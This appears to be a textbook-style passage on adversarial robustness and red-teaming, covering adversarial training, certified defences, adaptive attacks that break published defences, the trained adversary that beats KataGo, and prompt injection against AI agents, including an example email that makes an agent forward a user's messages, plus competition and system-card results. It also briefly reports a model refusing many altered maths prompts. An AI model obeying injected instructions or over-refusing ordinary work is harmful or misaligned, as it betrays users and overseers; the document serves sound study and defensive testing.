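Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call every dog a cat and got almost everything wrong. The new network must have learned faint patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

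Non-robust features resemble shortcuts, but they predict the label on new images from the same distribution, so ordinary testing cannot detect them. They also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had built adversarial examples that do not exploit them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The linear account is compatible with both kinds of example because it concerns the combined effect of many small changes, whatever pattern they form.

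### Adversarial training

Instead of the average loss on the training data, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the image. At each training step, the software attacks the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations to every update, so training takes several times as much computation.

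The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with large changes, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples those attacks produce but remained vulnerable to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained against projected gradient descent.

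Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on robust models seldom report by how much, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images, and by how many percentage points they trail both an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and the best ordinary model.

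| Dataset and allowed change | Robust models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Gap to similar design | Gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary model of similar design is the better measure of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ in other ways. This measure is still approximate, since Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for about half of the robust models. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. Some robust models were also trained on extra images, which could hide part of the loss.

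The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that accuracy falls because adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, which carry real information about the label. They also describe a simple problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it, so accuracy and robustness do not always conflict.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on this problem. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists as two versions of projected gradient descent, a method called FAB and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. In April 2026, the leading entries for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and two reference points on the CIFAR-10 list were:

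| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Second entry, MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The leading entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), used 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since the first successful adversarial training, with far more data. But all ten leading entries date from 2023 or 2024, and the best model still fails on more than a quarter of images after changes a person would hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

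### Randomized smoothing

The robust accuracies on the leaderboard come from attacks that might have missed something. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. To classify an image x, the software adds random noise to many copies of it, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change with an ℓ2 size below

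R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is

R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the worst-case classifier among those that give class A a probability of 0.9 around x. With two classes, this classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of class A to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, the probability is still 75% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64. Every other classifier with the same probabilities at x gives class A at least this probability after the same change, so the proof applies regardless of the network's design.

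This bound is proven for the worst case, so it also covers every accidental change within the radius, such as slight sensor noise. However, software can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

The certified region is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values to change by about five levels each. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only 0.4 levels, about a tenth of the limit for ImageNet attacks on RobustBench.

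Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. The best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Cohen and colleagues also show that no method could certify a larger radius than theirs from the two probabilities alone, so certifying one would require more information about the classifier.

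### Adaptive attacks

Most defences come without a proof of robustness, and many that looked strong failed against attacks designed for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which stop gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples but do not remove the examples. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

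Each source of obfuscation had its own remedy:

| Problem for the attacker | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A step in the defence has no usable gradient | Run the real step forwards, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| The defence is random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The defence runs a long loop, so the gradient vanishes or explodes | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

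The first remedy is simple when a defence cleans up an image before classifying it and the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original. The attacker can then compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy in these tests. The leaderboard's current figure for it is only slightly lower, at 44.04%, which is good evidence that the defence's robustness was real.

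Researchers were meanwhile starting to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They defeated all thirteen of the defences they selected from recent conferences, although nearly all had come with adaptive tests. The original testers had often reused an attack on an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

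One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to an image could alter which activations were kept, so the loss changed abruptly and its gradient gave an attacker no useful direction. The designers reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept much of its robustness, so adding the defence made the model less robust.

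Another defence looked for adversarial examples by adding noise and checking whether the network's scores changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the network's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even under noise. The detector then caught none of them, because it relied on signs of the usual attacks, which an attacker who knew this could avoid.

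Generative classifiers can avoid shortcuts, but one also failed under attack. It estimated its scores from random samples and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier gave a wrong answer.

These failures led to rules for testing a defence. The designer should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and try hard to break it. The attack should run until it stops improving, and its loss should be high only when the attack is close to success. Tramèr and colleagues also advise keeping attacks simple, aiming them at the most important parts of the defence, and using gradient-free methods where gradients are unreliable.

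Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is too weak: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds failures that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is that allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, so any failure means the search is at fault. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence can show none of these signs and still rely on obfuscated gradients.

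Researchers disagree about how much of this work a fixed test can replace. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but that was in 2020, before language models could write and test attack code. RobustBench argues that a standard test is usually accurate if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts, and its leaderboard includes results from adaptive attacks when they are lower. MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 list with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adaptive attack. A fixed test is a useful first filter, but its scores are least reliable for new kinds of defence.

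### Image generators and vision-language models

The same formulation applies to generative models, but the allowed changes, the loss and the definition of failure all need revision. A vision-language model, for example, receives an image v and a question q and writes an answer. An attacker who wants it to write a particular text t, made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, can solve

maximise Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v + δ, q) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

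Projected gradient descent still works on the pixels, since only the loss has changed. If the attacker does not know which question a user will ask, they can average the loss over many likely questions. Changing the question itself is harder, because words are discrete and the attacker cannot adjust them in small steps.

An attack with a fixed target text is easy to score. If the attacker only wants a wrong description of the picture, there is no single correct answer y to compare it with, so a judge has to decide whether the description is acceptable. An automated judge makes mistakes, and a search that maximises its score may find answers that the judge scores wrongly instead of real failures. A badly chosen loss causes the same problem in an attack on a classifier.

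An image generator G turns a prompt x′ and random starting noise z into a picture. If J measures how badly the picture fails the request, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise over x′ in S the average over z of J(G(x′, z), x′)

To estimate the average over z, the attacker can sample many values of z at each step of the attack, as they would against a randomised defence. If the attacker needs only one bad picture, the maximum over z is a better objective than the average. A diffusion model runs its network many times to make one picture, so the gradient through the whole process can vanish or explode, as it did in some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

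Choosing S is harder for prompts than for pixels. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog after its pixels change by a few brightness levels, but changing one word can change the meaning of a prompt. A tester might limit S to paraphrases of an ordinary prompt, but then someone has to decide which prompts mean the same thing. S should also exclude contradictory requests, because no picture could satisfy them.

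## Adversarial testing of game players, language models and agents

Game moves and words are discrete, so testers of game players, language models and agents mostly search for failures without using gradients. They train an opponent, ask people to write hard inputs, or have one language model repeatedly revise inputs for another.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win, and a tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

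In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients. The adversary learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It first played early versions of KataGo with little search, then stronger ones as it began to win, because without training it would have lost every game to the full program.

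The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary, which instead tricked KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% at 4,096 search visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% at 10 million visits. Training the new adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

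The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs can beat the adversary because it plays Go badly and its traps work only on programs like KataGo. This is good evidence that the adversary found a specific weakness rather than simply becoming a stronger player. Human experts have since learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo learns to choose winning moves, so it is not a generative model, but the case is useful because it clearly separates average from worst-case performance. A language model that fails on an odd input may lack the ability the task requires, but a lack of skill at Go can't explain KataGo's losses. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

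### Three defences for Go programs

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested whether three defences could protect KataGo from such attacks. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, which started a small share of the practice games from positions typical of the ring attack. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how the new adversaries performed.

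| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023 version) | a new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (December 2023 version) | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024 version) | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
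| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the compute spent on the version of KataGo it beat.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relies on attention, in case convolution caused the weakness. The new program reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore positions that both evaluate wrongly.

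The defences did help against familiar attacks. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and the final version was harder to beat when it searched more. But KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning to handle rings in general. Each new adversary needed only a slightly different ring, one that was longer or had other stones inside it, and human players hardly notice these differences.

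### Questions written to mislead a model

Researchers were looking for text that misleads models well before chatbots. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a sentence to passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The sentence looked like an answer to the question but did not change the correct one. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes a way to choose the distracting words. The researchers measured which words a question-answering model relied on most, then put some of them into phrases that added no information. Four such phrases reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made of words that had little influence on the model reduced it only to 27.1%, so the extra length was not the main problem. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported phrases found by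 automated search that each worked on many questions. They succeeded on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions put to one model, and partly carried over to models with different designs.

Adversarial NLI (2019) used three rounds of adversarial testing on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each round, people wrote examples while watching a model's answers and kept trying until it made a mistake. Other people checked the examples, and the researchers used them to train a stronger model for the next round. Dynabench, an online platform from 2021, offered the same method for several other tasks.

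The models in these studies are now outdated, and so are their scores. A lasting drawback of the method is that its questions are designed to make a particular model fail. A later model with different weaknesses may score well on them without being more robust overall.

### Irrelevant sentences found by search

*GSM-Symbolic* showed that an irrelevant clause could lower scores on maths problems. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, automated the search for such text with a method called CatAttack. One language model, GPT-4o, rewrote a problem in a way intended to keep its answer the same. A second, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve it, and a third checked the solution. If the solution was right, GPT-4o rewrote the problem again, up to 20 times. DeepSeek V3 stood in for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which is slower and costs more to run.

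The search started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved correctly and found changes that appeared to make it fail on 574 of them. R1 also appeared to fail on 114 of these altered problems. The researchers then checked the apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. The model's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent failures were genuine.

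From these, the researchers picked three sentences that they could attach to any problem. One was advice about saving money, another was a claim that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the last was a question about whether the answer might be around 175. The last is more a misleading hint than an irrelevant remark. A problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, almost three times its normal rate.

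These results are weaker than they look. On 225 problems, error rates of 1.5% and 4.5% amount to about three and ten errors. Testing three sentences also gives a model three chances to fail on each problem. With independent errors at a rate of 1.5%, a model would make at least one mistake in three attempts 4.4% of the time, and the paper does not make clear whether its baseline allows for this. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the paper lists these figures in the same order as the sentences, the one about cats had no effect on R1's accuracy. The sentences also made R1's answers more than one and a half times as long in 28% of cases, so users wait longer and pay more.

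Newer models withstand irrelevant text better on average, but the average can hide large changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without. They define instability as the average of |Δᵢ|, where Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i. If accuracy rises by 10 points on half of the questions and falls by 10 on the other half, the average change is zero, but the instability is 10 points. They also measured the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, after subtracting the instability and the drop that random variation alone would produce.

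| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Drop on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero between them. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether it would do better or worse. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and longer reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. The extra text was random, so a deliberate search might well find text that does more damage.

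*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 automatic changes to the text of competition maths problems. Frontier models mostly handled the changes, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models failed in several ways. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distracting details in Bangla maths problems still lowered small reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

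### Prompt injection and the AgentDojo test

An agent that can send email, run code or spend money can do more harm than a model that gets a maths problem wrong. An attacker can exploit such an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's recent messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent may forward the messages as if the user had requested it. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the email in one sequence of tokens, and can treat untrusted text as an instruction.

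A test has to measure useful work as well as resistance, because an agent that never opened an email would be safe from this attack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that each case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where untrusted text normally would, such as in the body of an email. The test then uses fixed rules to check the simulated accounts for whether each task was carried out, so no language model has to judge the result.

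Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 user tasks and carries out the attacker's task in ten cases, while another completes only 20 user tasks and never carries out the attacker's task. The attack success rate alone would favour the second agent, even though it fails most user tasks. AgentDojo also gives agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests to check that they can do them. Without this check, an agent that couldn't send a calendar entry would look robust to an attack that asked for one.

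An agent could still pass by ignoring every instruction in a document, but real documents often contain instructions that the user wants followed. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer test with longer tasks and both helpful and harmful instructions from third parties.

### A public competition

Fixed collections of attacks go out of date, so testers also ask people to invent new ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers took part in the work. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking.

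Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Real attackers rarely know so much about a conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But real attackers can try over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

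About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the participants were far from exhausting the attacks that worked.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, but no attack found against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models would therefore overstate the robustness of strong ones. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that current methods of training models to follow instructions share a weakness.

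### Results from the 2026 system cards

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers now report results on it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table gives the chance of a successful attack within one attempt and within 15. The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures come from Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

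| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September. Anthropic's September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and this change in the set of attacks is the most likely reason for the rise. The figures measure robustness to particular attacks, so a table that mixed results from different dates would be misleading.

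Comparisons between companies also need care. Anthropic's card uses 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's uses 1,810, so the two sets are similar but not identical. Both companies tested with some safeguards switched on. In Anthropic's tests, a safety filter could have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer a request in place of Fable 5.1. The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is probably too large for these differences to explain entirely. Both companies have since released newer models.

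When the competition's researchers reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, both older Google models. Neither figure indicates how the current Gemini 4 models would do.

An average over all scenarios can hide large differences between them. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. Most of the remaining successful attacks against Fable 5.1 in September also involved graphical interfaces.

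### Human and automated red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. Human attackers are inventive, but few are skilled. In the competition, a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one person contributed every attack in the family that worked in 21 scenarios. OpenAI argues that human testing cannot keep up as models improve, and has trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, much as KataGo was trained against its adversaries in the nine-round experiment.

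GPT-Red's attacks through documents and tools succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the reduction was only about threefold. The measures differ, since one is an average per attempt and the other counts 15 attempts, but one would expect a larger gain against GPT-Red, the company's own attacker, after training against it. In the Go study, KataGo likewise handled familiar adversaries but lost to new ones.

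A high score on an old test may only mean that developers have learned to handle its attacks. OpenAI partly guards against this in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model give harmful help. Half the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. Adaptive testing in 2025 broke most of the published defences examined.

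### General ability and robustness

Some results suggest that more capable models are harder to fool, as one might expect if they are better at telling a user's request from a stranger's. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the competition's attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest model, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also did better than their predecessors. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), false evidence caused a model with 14 billion parameters to get 65.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, compared with 19.3% for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 a wrong answer outright was more effective, changing at least 43.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

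Across all 13 models in the competition, however, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, was only −0.31. With so few models, chance could plausibly produce any correlation weaker than about 0.55 in either direction, so this result neither establishes a link nor rules out a moderate one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

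The ranking can also depend on the test. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was the most robust on Gray Swan's July benchmark. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The order was reversed on OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

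Longer reasoning has mixed effects too. The competition's attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it didn't. But *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were trained from, especially in wrong answers. They could then base an argument on those details.

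A model's robustness also depends on the type of attack. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested whether models would abandon a correct answer under pressure. GPT models mostly kept their answers when told that others disagreed, but abandoned them more often in response to emotional appeals and rudeness.

Robustness does improve from one generation to the next, but this is weak evidence that ability itself brings robustness, because developers train newer models specifically to resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. KataGo's record supports this conclusion, since it was extraordinarily skilled at Go and still lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

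## From attack results to an estimate of robustness

An attack success rate describes the result of one test, which used particular attacks, one version of a model and one way of judging its answers. People often quote it as evidence of something broader, such as how often the model will fail in use or whether it is safer than a rival. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this to generalizing from a clinical trial to a wider population of patients. The rate in the trial is only an estimate, and the researcher has to specify what it estimates.

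A single successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, however rarely the attack works. A failed search proves much less. For example, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the searches so far but does not rule one out.

A success rate alone doesn't give the probability of a breach. The risk in use also depends on how often people attack and what a successful attack lets them do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, but TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures are shares of attempts in its test environments.

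### Confidence bounds

Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 4.9%. Higher failure rates make that result even less likely, so if no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n when n trials produce no failures. With three failures in 300 trials, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%.

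The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and it assumes independent trials. If the 300 inputs were ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and the model treated all paraphrases of a request alike, the test would contain only 30 independent trials and the bound would be about 10%.

The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. This bound would apply to real websites only if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks found there, and an attacker can keep looking for a scenario unlike any of them.

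### Repeated attempts

A 2% success rate can mean very different things for an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt on every target has an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This is the same formula as pass@k, which measured whether a model could solve an easy question at least once. But if the attack always works on a fixed 2% of targets and never on the rest, more attempts don't raise the success rate. The table also includes a case between these extremes.

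| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every target | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% chance on a tenth of targets, none on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Certain success on 2% of targets, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Real results tend to fall between the first and last rows. Schneier on Security quotes Anthropic's July figures for Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. The next table compares those figures with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

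| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The difference was much larger in the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, which was run without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 95% by the 16th attempt, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Some targets evidently resisted far better than others. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts, so a tester has to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

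Researchers have often compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of Llama 2, a 2023 model, that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the established attack used a single answer per request. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

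Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judging systems, so the comparison is rough, but much of the earlier attacks' reported success may have come from repetition. A new attack should at least beat repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

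### Grader error

A grader is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is

t · α + f · (1 − α)

With α = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%, the reported rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. If the developer halved the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 12%. It would still be 10% for a model on which no attack succeeded.

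A tester who knows the grader's error rates can solve for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the grader actually flagged 8% of safe answers, the same reported 14% would imply a true rate of 7.3%. When failures are rare, the tester needs to know f precisely.

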